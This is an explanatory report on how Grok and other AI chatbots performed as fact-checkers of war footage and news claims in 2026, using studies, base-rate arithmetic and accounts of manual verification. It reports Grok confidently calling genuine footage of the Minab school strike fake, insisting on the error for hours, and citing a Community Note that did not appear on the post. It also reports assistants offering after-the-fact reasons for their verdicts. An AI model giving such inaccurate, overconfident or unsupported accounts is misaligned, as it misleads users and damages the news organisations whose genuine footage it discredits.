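Balanced accuracy does not measure how likely a video is to be fake when the checker labels it fake. That likelihood also depends on what share of the videos people ask about are fakes.

Suppose a checker catches 63% of fakes and passes 63% of real clips, about the same balanced accuracy as Gemini in RA-Bench. Users ask it about 100 clips, 20 of which are fake.

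The checker catches 63% of the 20 fakes, or about 13, and wrongly flags 37% of the 80 real clips, or about 30. A "fake" verdict is therefore right about 30% of the time.

If 50 of the 100 clips are fake, the same checker catches about 32 of them and wrongly flags about 18 real ones, so a "fake" verdict is right 63% of the time.

| | 20 fakes in 100 clips | 50 fakes in 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes labelled fake | 12.6 | 31.5 |
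| Real clips labelled fake | 29.6 | 18.5 |
| Chance that a "fake" verdict is right | 30% | 63% |
| Chance that a "real" verdict is right | 87% | 63% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but when most clips are real, it has many more chances to flag a real clip by mistake than to catch a fake. In the first column, someone who called every clip real without watching any would be right about 80 of them, while the checker would be right about 63.

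In the first column, the verdict raises the chance that a clip is real by only seven points, from 80% to 87%.

A "real" verdict is even weaker evidence when the checker hardly ever says "fake". Suppose a checker catches 5% of fakes, as Grok did in NewsGuard's test, and calls every other clip real. It will call 99 of the 100 clips in the first column real, and 80 of those 99 will be real. The verdict should therefore raise the user's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

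Nobody knows what share of the war videos that people asked Grok about were fake. It was probably higher than the share among all war videos on X, because people are more likely to ask about a clip that looks suspicious. The share would also have changed from day to day, as new fakes appeared and new strikes produced real footage. So the same verdict from the same model could be more likely to be right on one day than on the next, and users would have no way to tell.

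## How often is Grok right, and do other assistants do better?

Grok's accuracy depends heavily on what people ask it. In February 2026, it correctly answered 95% of questions about that day's BBC news. In a test published a month earlier, it failed to recognise AI-generated videos 95% of the time. Google's Gemini did about as well on the news and only somewhat better on the videos, so most of this weakness is not unique to Grok. Nobody appears to have measured how often any assistant was right about footage from the Iran war.

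### The airport video of June 2025

DFRLab studied Grok during the earlier war between Israel and Iran. Its researchers used a social media monitoring tool to collect about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they identified nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification, including whether a video was fake or old.

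The researchers did not grade all of these 130,000 posts, so the total shows how much people used Grok to check the war but not how often it was right. To assess accuracy, they looked closely at a few cases, mainly the AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which had more than 6.8 million views.

The person who uploaded the video insisted it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it contradicted him, but other users kept asking. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies accepted the damage as real, or 34% including those that named a different airport.

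Mantzarlis advises against relying on a single Grok check of conflict imagery, but also writes that its assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale". The airport video shows how both can be true. About two-thirds of Grok's early replies did not present the damage as real, so someone who read them all and followed the majority would probably have reached the right conclusion, while a user who asked once had about a one in three chance of a wrong answer.

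Indicator uses this idea in a public tracker, which shows the median of Grok's replies about each heavily queried post. The median is useful when a minority of the replies are wrong, but it would not help with a video that Grok gets wrong most of the time.

Grok's answers became more accurate and consistent once it could cite the Community Note. But it was repeating a judgement that X users had already made, so the improvement isn't evidence that it had become better at judging video.

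Grok also contradicted itself on questions that involved no footage. It told one user that the account Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, and told another that it was not. So the contradictions in March 2026 were not new, and difficulty interpreting video is not their only cause.

### Does Grok agree with professional fact-checkers?

The largest study of Grok's fact-checks covers ordinary posts on X. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The paper's February 2026 version included 1,671,841 requests, and a newer version includes 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

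*@Grok Is This True?* compared the assistants' answers with professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same posts. In a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

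In the newer version, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With a sample this size, the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The 57.9% figure measures how often Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers, so it does not mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42% of posts. Grok's ratings were about as close to a professional's as another professional's were. Suppose, for illustration, that the only possible ratings are true and false, and that each fact-checker independently gets 72% of posts right. Two of them will agree on about 60% of posts (0.72² + 0.28²), close to what the researchers found. A checker that was always right would still agree with either of them only 72% of the time.

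Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false, so at least one of them was wrong in each of those cases.

### Why this result does not extend to footage

A typical claim in a post is about politics or the economy. If the facts are on record, Grok can run a text search for them, and a human fact-checker will probably read many of the same pages. But a video filmed an hour ago may have no written record for Grok to search.

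Probably few of the 188 posts involved checking whether footage was authentic. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, only about 5% of requests did. If the proportion was similar here, about nine posts did, and getting all nine wrong would have lowered Grok's overall agreement by no more than five points.

The human standard would also be different. Professionals often disagree about whether a political claim is false or merely misleading, which helps explain why they matched each other only 59.3% of the time. They have much less room to disagree about where a building is. Nilo Tabrizy and two other researchers found the same coordinates for the school in Minab, while Grok named schools in two other countries. If professionals agreed on nearly every video in a sample, a chatbot that agreed with them 58% of the time would be far behind.

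Grok-3 was also old by the time of the war. A newer model may be better or worse at checking claims, but looking up a fact would still be a different task from identifying a video.

### How well do assistants handle the news?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February, finishing six days before the war began. They were Grok 4, two versions of Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers wrote 2,100 questions about details such as exact figures, places and times, using reports published the same day by six regional BBC services.

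Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The six chatbots averaged between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the regional services, including Arabic, but only 79.3% for Hindi. Persian was not among the languages.

Grok can therefore find fresh information well when it exists. But a BBC journalist had already established the answer to every question in this test. Someone who asks about a new video of smoke over a street also wants Grok to establish what the video shows, as the journalist would.

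Assistants appear to do much worse in other tests of how they handle news. Forum AI asked Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 3,100 questions about politics, foreign affairs and other news subjects. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok did worst, with errors in almost 52% of its election answers.

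A score of 95% and an error rate of 52% can be compatible, because the researchers counted different things. Suzgun and colleagues asked for specific details, while Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. If an answer contains 14 facts, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 51%. The subjects also differed, and election questions may be harder.

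Grok's competitors have the same trouble. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot in 14 languages. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem, about 31% had problems with sources, and 20% had factual inaccuracies. The study did not include Grok, so it can't show whether Grok was better or worse, but it does show that assistants often cite sources that don't support their answers.

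### How well do they reject false stories?

Wartime users often want to know whether a story is false. NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran a test closer to this use with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by people aligned with those governments, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true and asked why it had happened.

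NewsGuard put the 30 questions to Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI, all with internet access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Under NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer counted as a debunking only if it was right at the beginning, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the correct conclusion. An answer that repeated the falsehood and added a warning six paragraphs later did not count.

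The chatbots also failed less often than traditional search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. So asking an assistant can be a sensible first step in checking a written rumour.

However, some of the false stories were about seven months old by July, so journalists had had time to debunk them. The test also used only English, whereas Grok's errors in March were in several languages. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a similar figure for an earlier test in January, in which 11 chatbots, including Grok and Claude, repeated false claims on topics in the news more than 28% of the time.

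Claude's accuracy, like Grok's, appears to depend partly on the sources it finds. In NPR's test, outlets aligned with the three governments appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This does not prove that the outlets caused the failures, since a story with few reliable sources would be harder for any assistant. But the pattern is consistent with searches returning the rumour instead of a correction.

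Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. That is good advice when the evidence is on the web, but when users objected that Grok had mistaken an Israeli strike on Beirut for fireworks in Valencia, Grok gave them another wrong city.

### The same pictures put to several assistants

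The comparisons that use pictures or video are smaller, and none of the assistants does well in them. In NewsGuard's test of Sora videos without watermarks, Grok and ChatGPT differed by only one answer, which is too little to favor either. Gemini did better but still failed in more than three-quarters of its answers.

All three said that a generated video of an airline employee removing a passenger for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat was real. ChatGPT and Gemini also accepted a fake arrest of a six-year-old by an American immigration officer as real, and told NewsGuard that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. Grok made the same mistake about Tel Aviv when it treated reports of real events as evidence about a particular video.

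Another result from Chomnalez and Marchl casts doubt on the assistants' explanations. When the watermark was visible, the three usually pointed to it and also listed distortions and unnatural lighting as signs of AI. The same 20 videos had the same distortions and lighting without the watermark, but the assistants mostly missed them. They had probably detected the watermark and then added other reasons.

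Grok was clearly worse than the other assistants at using the watermark to spot fakes. Gemini never failed when the watermark was in place. It also correctly identified images from Google's generator Nano Banana Pro in all five of NewsGuard's tests, even after the analysts had removed the visible marks. Google says Gemini can check for an invisible mark, but this would not have helped with a fake made in Sora.

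From February, Full Fact's journalists tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini on fakes and false claims that were circulating at the time, and recorded 39 major errors (Full Fact, 2026). This is a count, not an error rate, so it can't be compared with the percentages from the other tests.

Full Fact's trial included the video of the Glasgow fire that a Turkish-language account had claimed was in Tel Aviv. Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models all got it wrong. This is the most direct evidence that other assistants shared one of Grok's mistakes from the Iran war, but it is only one clip, and two other Gemini models were not listed among those that failed.

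In 2025, Full Fact found that both Grok and the AI overviews in Google Lens, Google's image search tool, wrongly described fake imagery as showing a real attack on a train at Huntingdon in England. Gemini, like Grok, gave the Guardian an answer about the Minab graves that its sources did not support.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven AI models, including Grok, Gemini, Claude and two versions of ChatGPT, ten photographs from major news agencies. The photographs were all genuine and showed the kinds of events that often attract misinformation. The researchers asked whether each photograph was real, who took it, and where and when. The models dated from 2025. Columbia Journalism Review concluded that such tools "often get it wrong" when accuracy matters most, as in conflicts and disasters.

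The Tow Center's test covers the rejection or misidentification of real material, which NewsGuard's does not. The two tests used different models and questions, so combining their results into a single score would be misleading. Claude was included in the Tow Center's test but not in NewsGuard's video test, so it is unclear how it would have done on the same fakes.

### Before and after a fact-check

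Full Fact tested the assistants before and after it published its fact-check of each item, and several models gave misinformation both times. A published fact-check evidently doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find it or use it correctly.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an evaluation of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It did not include Grok. The researchers asked the models to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled on their own but did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

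ASL19 says earlier research found the same for Grok when it had access to relevant fact-checks, and believes its own count of Grok's mentions of Factnameh supports this. The count is weaker evidence because it does not compare the accuracy of replies that mentioned Factnameh with the accuracy of those that did not.

These results are consistent with each other if an assistant can fail at either of two steps, finding the fact-check and applying it to the right picture. Researchers who supply the evidence remove the first step, and a written claim makes the second fairly easy. On X, Grok has to do both, sometimes within minutes of a video appearing and before any fact-check has been published.

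### What is peculiar to Grok?

Other assistants make most of the same errors. ChatGPT and Gemini accept AI-generated videos as real, give the wrong location for real ones and cite reports that do not support their answers. Inconsistency is common too. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses leading chatbots' answers to 22 questions, including some on contested British topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some models were inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

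Grok did worse than its competitors in two of the comparisons, on visible watermarks and on election questions. Neither comparison tested the assistants on war footage, but both are reasons not to assume that all assistants are equally good. Grok was among the best on other tasks, such as same-day news.

A bigger difference is that Grok replies publicly on X. Its wrong answers appear in the thread under the video, where they can mislead people who never asked anything, while a wrong answer from ChatGPT is normally seen only by the person who asked. Alt News points out that users do not have to leave X to consult Grok, and that it almost always copies their tone and language. Both make it easier to ask Grok, and perhaps to believe its answer.

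Being on X may also make Grok less accurate. The bot on X agreed with fact-checkers less often than they agreed with each other, while versions of Grok outside X did about as well as the fact-checkers. The difference could come from the posts around a question, the short replies or a different model. To find out which, someone would have to ask the same model the same question on X and off it.

Grok also differs in how its owner promotes it. When NewsGuard asked about detecting AI-generated videos, OpenAI said that ChatGPT could not do it, and Google said it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. Musk, however, told X users in the first week of the war to fact-check any post with Grok. Grok's own answer was more cautious when Alt News asked whether it was a dependable source for fact-checks: "not a fully dependable standalone source".

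In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from AI models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers revealed which model had written the fact-checks, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Since AI fact-checks can change what people believe, inaccurate ones can presumably mislead them.

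### Do any of the tests cover the model from March?

Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast are the models most likely to have answered users on X at the start of the war, but neither is named in any of the tests.

| Test | Data from | Grok version | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | June 2025 | Not named | One AI-generated video | 31% of replies accepted it before the Community Note |
| Renault and colleagues, newer version | February to September 2025 | Grok-3 | Claims in 188 posts | 57.9% agreement with a fact-checker |
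| Chomnalez and Marchl | Published January 2026 | Not named | 20 generated videos without watermarks | 95% of answers failed |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Grok 4 | Questions about same-day news | 95.0% correct |
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Grok 4 | Fakes and false claims online | Wrong about the Glasgow fire |
| NPR | July 2026 | Not named | 15 false stories | About 75% debunked, averaged over six chatbots |

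Full Fact's trial comes closest, because it continued into the war and included a clip that people were asking Grok about on X. NPR's test took place more than two months after Grok 4.3 was released, so it probably used a successor to the March models, but its questions were about written stories. Gazzetta's August audit tested a named successor, Grok 4.6, but on political questions in Persian and English.

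A newer Grok may well be better at checking footage. The scores on news and false stories can't show whether it is, because Grok 4 was already scoring 95% on the news in the month Full Fact began recording Grok's mistakes about fakes.

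## How far did the wrong answers spread, and who corrected them?

Most Grok replies reach only a few dozen people. The wrong answers about Iran did more damage when users repeated them as proof, especially against news organisations that had published genuine footage of the bombed school in Minab. Journalists and other X users made most of the corrections, often hours or days later. X acted against people who posted AI-generated war videos without labelling them, but its new rule did not cover Grok's answers.

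### How many people see a reply?

In the 169,137 exchanges that Bobek and colleagues collected in the spring of 2025, X had displayed the median Grok reply 44 times, and it had no likes, reposts or replies. Almost 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread, so Grok's answers appeared further down, where casual readers rarely look. The researchers think this likely explains the low figures.

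For comparison, Grok replied 312 times under the AI-generated video of a ruined airport in June 2025. If each reply had 44 impressions, the total would be about 13,700, equal to 0.2% of the video's 6.8 million views.

However, the median doesn't show how far the most-read replies spread, because a reply seen by a million people affects it no more than one seen by 45. The sample also included jokes, image requests and general questions, and only 17.8% of the requests were for verification. A fact-check under a viral missile video may well have more readers than a joke between friends. The BBC and RTÉ reports on Grok's errors in March don't give view counts for its replies, so the direct audience for those errors is unknown.

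### Answers used against news organisations

After the strike on Minab, the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE and other outlets published a picture of the destruction, which some X users called a fake. Grok told people who asked about the picture that it was old, and they relied on that answer, according to the EBU. The picture was genuine and was not from the 2021 attack in Kabul.

Montserrat Rigall of RTVE's fact-checking team wrote that Grok "insisted on its mistake" for hours and called the media reports a hoax. Meanwhile, it accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

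Grok also wrongly said that a video of the bombed school, which the Spanish news agency EFE had just posted, was an old clip from Kabul. Ara's *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026) reports that a committee representing EFE's journalists complained publicly and received many offensive comments. Grok later corrected the error, but the correction did not go viral. BOOM reproduces one of Grok's corrected answers in Spanish, which named EFE as a source for the bombing.

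In Germany, people accused the public broadcaster ZDF of passing off a 2014 video from Peshawar as footage of Minab. Correctiv (2026), a German fact-checking organisation, found that ZDF had shown authentic footage and that Grok was wrong.

The Spanish and German accusations contradicted each other, since footage of the same school could not be from both Kabul and Peshawar. But someone who saw only one accusation would not have known that. The accusers could also cite a named attack and a date, which is more persuasive than calling a broadcaster a liar.

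It isn't clear how many people believed the accusations. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already spreading, so their articles about RTVE and ZDF suggest that the accusations had a sizeable audience. The articles don't show how much of that audience came from Grok, and users who were already denying the strike might have accused the broadcasters without it.

People had used Grok's answers this way before. RTÉ reports that when Grok misidentified the photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza in July 2025, users repeated its claim and called for the genuine picture to be flagged as misinformation.

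### A minute for Grok, seven hours for a note

Grok replies much faster than Community Notes appear. In Wack and Warren's sample from the two months before the war, Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. When a post received a Community Note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Of the 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, only 968 (3.3%) displayed a note when the researchers checked, at least seven months later. The share was 3.0% for posts about war and geopolitics. The 7.3-hour wait therefore describes only the small minority of posts that got a visible note.

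Most of the delay in displaying notes seems to come from waiting for enough raters with different views to agree, rather than from writing the notes. Contributors had written at least one note on 4,565 of the posts, and for 45.5% of those, the first note came before the first request to Grok. But only 55 posts displayed a note by the time of that first request.

Bobek and colleagues found a median delay of 21 hours between a post and its first visible note in 2025. Wack and Warren measured from the first question instead of the post, so the two figures don't show whether notes have become faster. In the earlier study, the median request for verification came six hours after the post, by which time many people could already have seen and shared it.

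Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how many times people asked Grok about a post and whether the post received a visible Community Note. They suggest that X could use these questions to identify posts that need checking. Their finding is compatible with the fall in Community Notes activity after Grok's introduction, because that fall was measured across the whole platform, while they compared individual posts.

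AI programs also write some of the notes. X began letting them contribute in September 2025. By early January they were writing about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful, up from 11% in December, according to Indicator. This could produce more notes, but they would still have to wait for raters.

Grok's speed is useful only if readers can tell good answers from bad ones. That is hard when most answers name no source and Grok hardly ever declines to judge, as in Wack and Warren's sample. In that sample, 5% of requests were about the authenticity of images and videos. This probably understates how often people ask about footage, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", a more natural question to ask about a video.

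### Why no note could confirm the Minab video

Contributors can use Community Notes to warn readers about a fake, but not to tell them that a disputed video is genuine. When they write a note, they must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". X shows "not misleading" notes to other raters but never displays them under the post, however good their ratings are.

X stopped giving these notes a rating status in March 2022, after finding that raters often thought the posts did not need a note. It later resumed rating them but still does not display them, although it plans to eventually, according to its documentation. Wack and Warren checked the system's published code in August 2026 and found the filter that excludes them.

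The rule affects the 2,981 notes in the sample that confirmed posts, which made up 27.3% of all notes on those posts. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes warning about a post (60.6% versus 50.0%), but none of the confirming notes appeared publicly.

If somebody posts the real Minab video and Grok tells users that it shows Kabul, a contributor who has matched the building to a satellite image cannot add a note with that finding to the video. The contributor can only add notes to posts that deny the strike or to Grok's own reply, as users did when Grok said Tehran's burning canals were in Los Angeles.

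However, notes on replies are hardly ever displayed. Of the 5,384 replies in Wack and Warren's full collection that people had asked Grok about, only one had a displayed note. Even a displayed note would correct only one of Grok's replies, and Grok could repeat the mistake in the next thread.

Community Notes are much better suited to correcting Grok when it accepts a fake than when it rejects real footage. Later viewers of the fake can see a note correcting it, but there is no equivalent place to correct a wrong rejection. This gap could matter a great deal, because Grok's verdicts suggest that people often doubt accurate posts. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, though its verdicts are not a reliable measure of the truth.

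### Did Grok take its answers back?

Grok corrected some of its wrong answers, but the corrections would not have reached everyone who had seen them. Its reply placing the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv was later deleted from X, according to RTÉ, which does not say who deleted it or when. Grok corrected its answer about the Minab video for some users, but it did not retract its answer about the canals even when Nikita Bier asked it to.

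Some corrections did not last. Grok misidentified a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished girl in Gaza. When challenged in August 2025, it replied, "I do not spread fake news", but it repeated the same wrong answer the next day.

A newspaper can add a correction to the article that contained the mistake, but Grok normally corrects itself in a new reply to whoever complained. That reply is likely to reach as few people as any other Grok reply, and anyone who has already repeated the first answer may never see it. Deleting the wrong reply stops new readers from finding it, but doesn't inform the people who have already read it and makes the mistake harder for researchers to study.

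*Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es with the University of Jaén, gives the best evidence on whether Grok improved after the war. It examined Grok's answers about 46 viral items related to the football World Cup between 13 June and 20 July. The researchers asked Grok many of the questions themselves and collected its answers to other users. They compared 317 of its verdicts with Maldita.es' fact-checks.

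| Material | Correct verdicts | Total verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claims | 69 | 72 | 95.8% |
| Images and videos | 121 | 245 | 49.4% |

Grok's accuracy did not noticeably improve after Maldita.es published a fact-check. Its answers also changed without any new evidence. Under one post with doctored pictures of the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Grok described them as genuine three times, then as edited, then as genuine again, all in less than six hours, according to Laboratorio de Periodismo's *Grok falla en la mitad de las verificaciones de imágenes y vídeos* (2026).

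Most of the items were false or misleading, so the 49.4% result mainly shows how Grok handles fakes and is not a balanced accuracy. In the same study, Grok also said that a genuine video of a Barcelona skyscraper lit up with the Spanish flag was fake, and cited a Community Note that did not appear on the post.

Grok's warnings about uncertainty did not help much either. In 37 replies about images or videos, Grok included a warning that AI-generated material was hard to identify but gave a verdict anyway, and 23 of those verdicts were wrong or only partly right.

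The World Cup results seem to conflict with Grok's response to the 2025 airport video, when it began citing a Community Note about a minute after the note appeared. This may be because a note is attached to the post, whereas Grok has to search for a fact-check on another website and recognise that it concerns the same picture. Only three of the 358 Grok replies in the Spanish study linked to the specific document supporting them, so users could rarely check whether Grok had found the right one.

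### X's rule on AI-generated war videos

In the first week of the war, X announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their payments from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days. A second violation would mean permanent suspension from the programme, according to AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*.

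Bier said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization", that is, to attract views for money. He also said X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All of them were hacked, and they had been renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the attack, which suggests that whoever ran them was already preparing for a war.

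The 31 accounts show that some people were posting fakes in bulk, but they don't establish the 99% figure. X does not publish how many accounts are in the programme or what they earn. The figure also counts accounts rather than views, so an account run by a government or its supporters might belong to the remaining 1% and still reach more people than hundreds of small accounts.

X probably pays little for any one video. Timothy Graham, the digital media researcher, estimated for the BBC that X pays about $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users. Even if every viewer were verified, a video with 30 million impressions would earn $240 to $360. But an AI-generated video takes minutes to make, and someone with 31 accounts can post many. Creators need a paid subscription and five million impressions in three months to join the payment programme, so a shocking fake could also help an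 account get in.

AFP's reporting suggests that the rule may have had little effect in its first days. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, said his feeds were "still flooded" with AI-generated war content. One AI clip of a supposed Iranian nuclear-capable strike on Israel had more views than Bier's announcement. Bier asked a premium account to label its video of the Burj Khalifa on fire, but the account ignored him, and the video stayed up and passed two million views.

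Many people who post fakes are not in the payment programme, so the rule does not penalise them. X also has to identify the videos. Alexios Mantzarlis told AFP that people can strip out the metadata (information stored in a file about how it was made) and that Community Notes are relatively rare. He thought X was unlikely to catch most AI-generated videos while rarely penalising real ones. X would miss many fakes if it required strong proof, but would punish people who had posted real footage if it did not.

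Mantzarlis still called the policy "a reasonable countermeasure" because it reduces the incentive to post fakes. Fewer fakes would also mean fewer chances for Grok to mislabel one as real.

But the rule could not correct Grok's answers. Grok does not depend on creator payments, and its mistakes were mostly written replies, not unlabelled videos. The Minab, Tehran and Glasgow footage was genuine, so posting it did not break the rule, and Grok would have made the same errors about it even if X had removed every AI-generated video. As announced, the rule covers only videos, so it would not apply to the AI-generated image that Grok posted to support its answer to Tal Hagin.

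X said little about Grok's part in the problem. It did not answer questions from the BBC and RTÉ, and it did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok in April 2025. It is examining whether xAI lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its models, not whether Grok's answers are accurate.

### Fewer people could ask in public

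On 12 March, during the war, X began limiting Grok's replies in threads to Premium and Premium+ subscribers, whose plans start at about $8 and $40 a month. Everyone else could still question Grok in its own tab or on its website, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026).

There is no good evidence that the errors about Iran prompted this. In *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, Landymore speculates about several motives, including saving money, tidying up xAI before a stock market listing and controlling an unruly chatbot.

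The restriction could have shut out most of the people who had been asking Grok. Bobek and colleagues found that only 11% to 13% of those who tagged Grok in the spring of 2025 had verified accounts. Verification is not the same as a subscription, and the users of March 2026 may have been different, but they would have to have been very different for most of them to be subscribers.

A paywall reduces the number of wrong answers in public threads but doesn't make the answers more accurate. Someone who can no longer tag Grok may ask the same question in private, where a wrong answer misleads fewer people but nobody else can challenge it. Grok still replies publicly to subscribers.

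X later relaxed the rule, and by October 2026 it limited replies to Premium subscribers only at times of high demand, according to Wack and Warren. Grok also answered fewer questions during the World Cup, replying to 54.9% of the Maldita.es researchers' questions about posts from June but only 25.6% of those about posts from July. Limits on free accounts might explain part of the fall, but the researchers could not determine the cause.

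Demand for Grok is likely to be high in the first days of a war. Under the October rule, free users might then be unable to ask Grok under a post, while subscribers could still get an answer in about a minute.

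## What can check war footage in the first hours?

A person with a web browser can often show within an hour that a war video is old or comes from somewhere else. Confirming that a new video is genuine usually takes longer, because it requires working out where and when it was filmed and finding other evidence of the same event. An AI assistant can speed up parts of this work, mainly by describing what the video shows and finding checks that other people have published.

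### Six checks and what they can prove

Fact-checkers rarely publish how long each step took, so the times in the table are rough estimates. One recorded time is the half hour the journalist Nilo Tabrizy spent searching along a road in Minab for the bombed school.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | The clip is older than the event, or its maker disclosed the use of AI | Whether an even earlier copy exists | 5 to 30 minutes |
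| Run key frames through reverse image search | The same pictures appeared before | Whether a clip with no matches is genuine | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Geolocate it | Which place the picture shows | The date, and whether somebody altered the picture | Half an hour to several days |
| Date it by weather, shadows or damage | Whether it fits the claimed day | The year, if shadows are the only clue | Half an hour to several hours |
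| Compare it with independent footage | Whether other cameras recorded the same thing | Everything, if no other footage exists yet | Minutes to weeks |
| Look for a watermark | A particular company's AI tool made or edited it | How much AI changed, and whether another tool made it | A few minutes |

Finding an older copy of a video or photograph can immediately show that it isn't footage of the current war. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), published by PolitiFact, describes a video of a huge explosion that X users linked to the war. The video showed a 2015 chemical warehouse accident in Tianjin, China. Another user posted a photograph of soldiers who had supposedly just captured towns in northern Israel. A reverse image search led to a Reuters picture of a Hezbollah exercise in May 2023.

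Finding no old copy proves much less, because a genuine video from an hour ago and one generated an hour ago would both have no older copies. The search helps with AI-generated material mainly when it leads to the person who made it. In June 2025, Full Fact traced a picture of missiles over Tel Aviv to a digital creator who had also posted what appeared to be the prompt. His name was on the full image, but people had cropped it out. One copy, captioned "This is not AI. This is Tel Aviv", had more than 18,000 shares.

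It also helps to check who runs the account. During the war, an X account with the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, posted fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. According to DW, the company had announced in February that any account using its name on X was an impersonator.

### The fake satellite picture of Bahrain

On the second day of the war, two satellite pictures posted by *The Tehran Times* began to spread. The newspaper said they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after Iran destroyed it. The post had more than 950,000 views by the time DW examined it, and copies spread in several languages.

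The caption named the wrong country. DW identified the site as the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, the headquarters of the Fifth Fleet. Identifying the site corrected the caption, but geolocation could not have exposed the "after" picture as a fake, because the picture showed the layout of a real base.

Comparing the fake with the original picture was more useful. BBC Verify found that the fake appeared to be based on publicly available satellite imagery from February 2025, and DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image dated 10 February that year. Three vehicles outside the base were in exactly the same positions in the genuine image and in the fake, which was supposedly taken a year later.

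People often have a regular parking space, so each vehicle might have a one in ten chance of being in the same spot a year later. If the vehicles moved independently, the chance of all three matching would then be one in a thousand. The match would be weaker evidence if the vehicles had been out of use and never moved. But DW also found that buildings changed shape between the two pictures, and a missile strike would not explain that if the buildings are intact in their new shapes.

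Shadows can also help date a picture. An upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* ÷ tan(*a*), where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. At midday in Bahrain, the sun is about 49° high on 10 February and about 56° high on 1 March, so a ten-metre mast would cast a shadow of roughly eight and a half metres on the first date and less than seven on the second. A checker would need to know the time of day and could not determine the year, because the sun follows almost the same path every year. The BBC and DW do not mention a shadow check, and the vehicles made one unnecessary.

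Independent footage shows that Iran did hit the base. BBC Verify authenticated several videos of drones and missiles striking it on the first day of the war, and DW notes that genuine satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus show damage there. Someone who learned only that the picture was fake might have concluded that the base was unharmed, so a full answer to "is this real?" would also have confirmed the attack.

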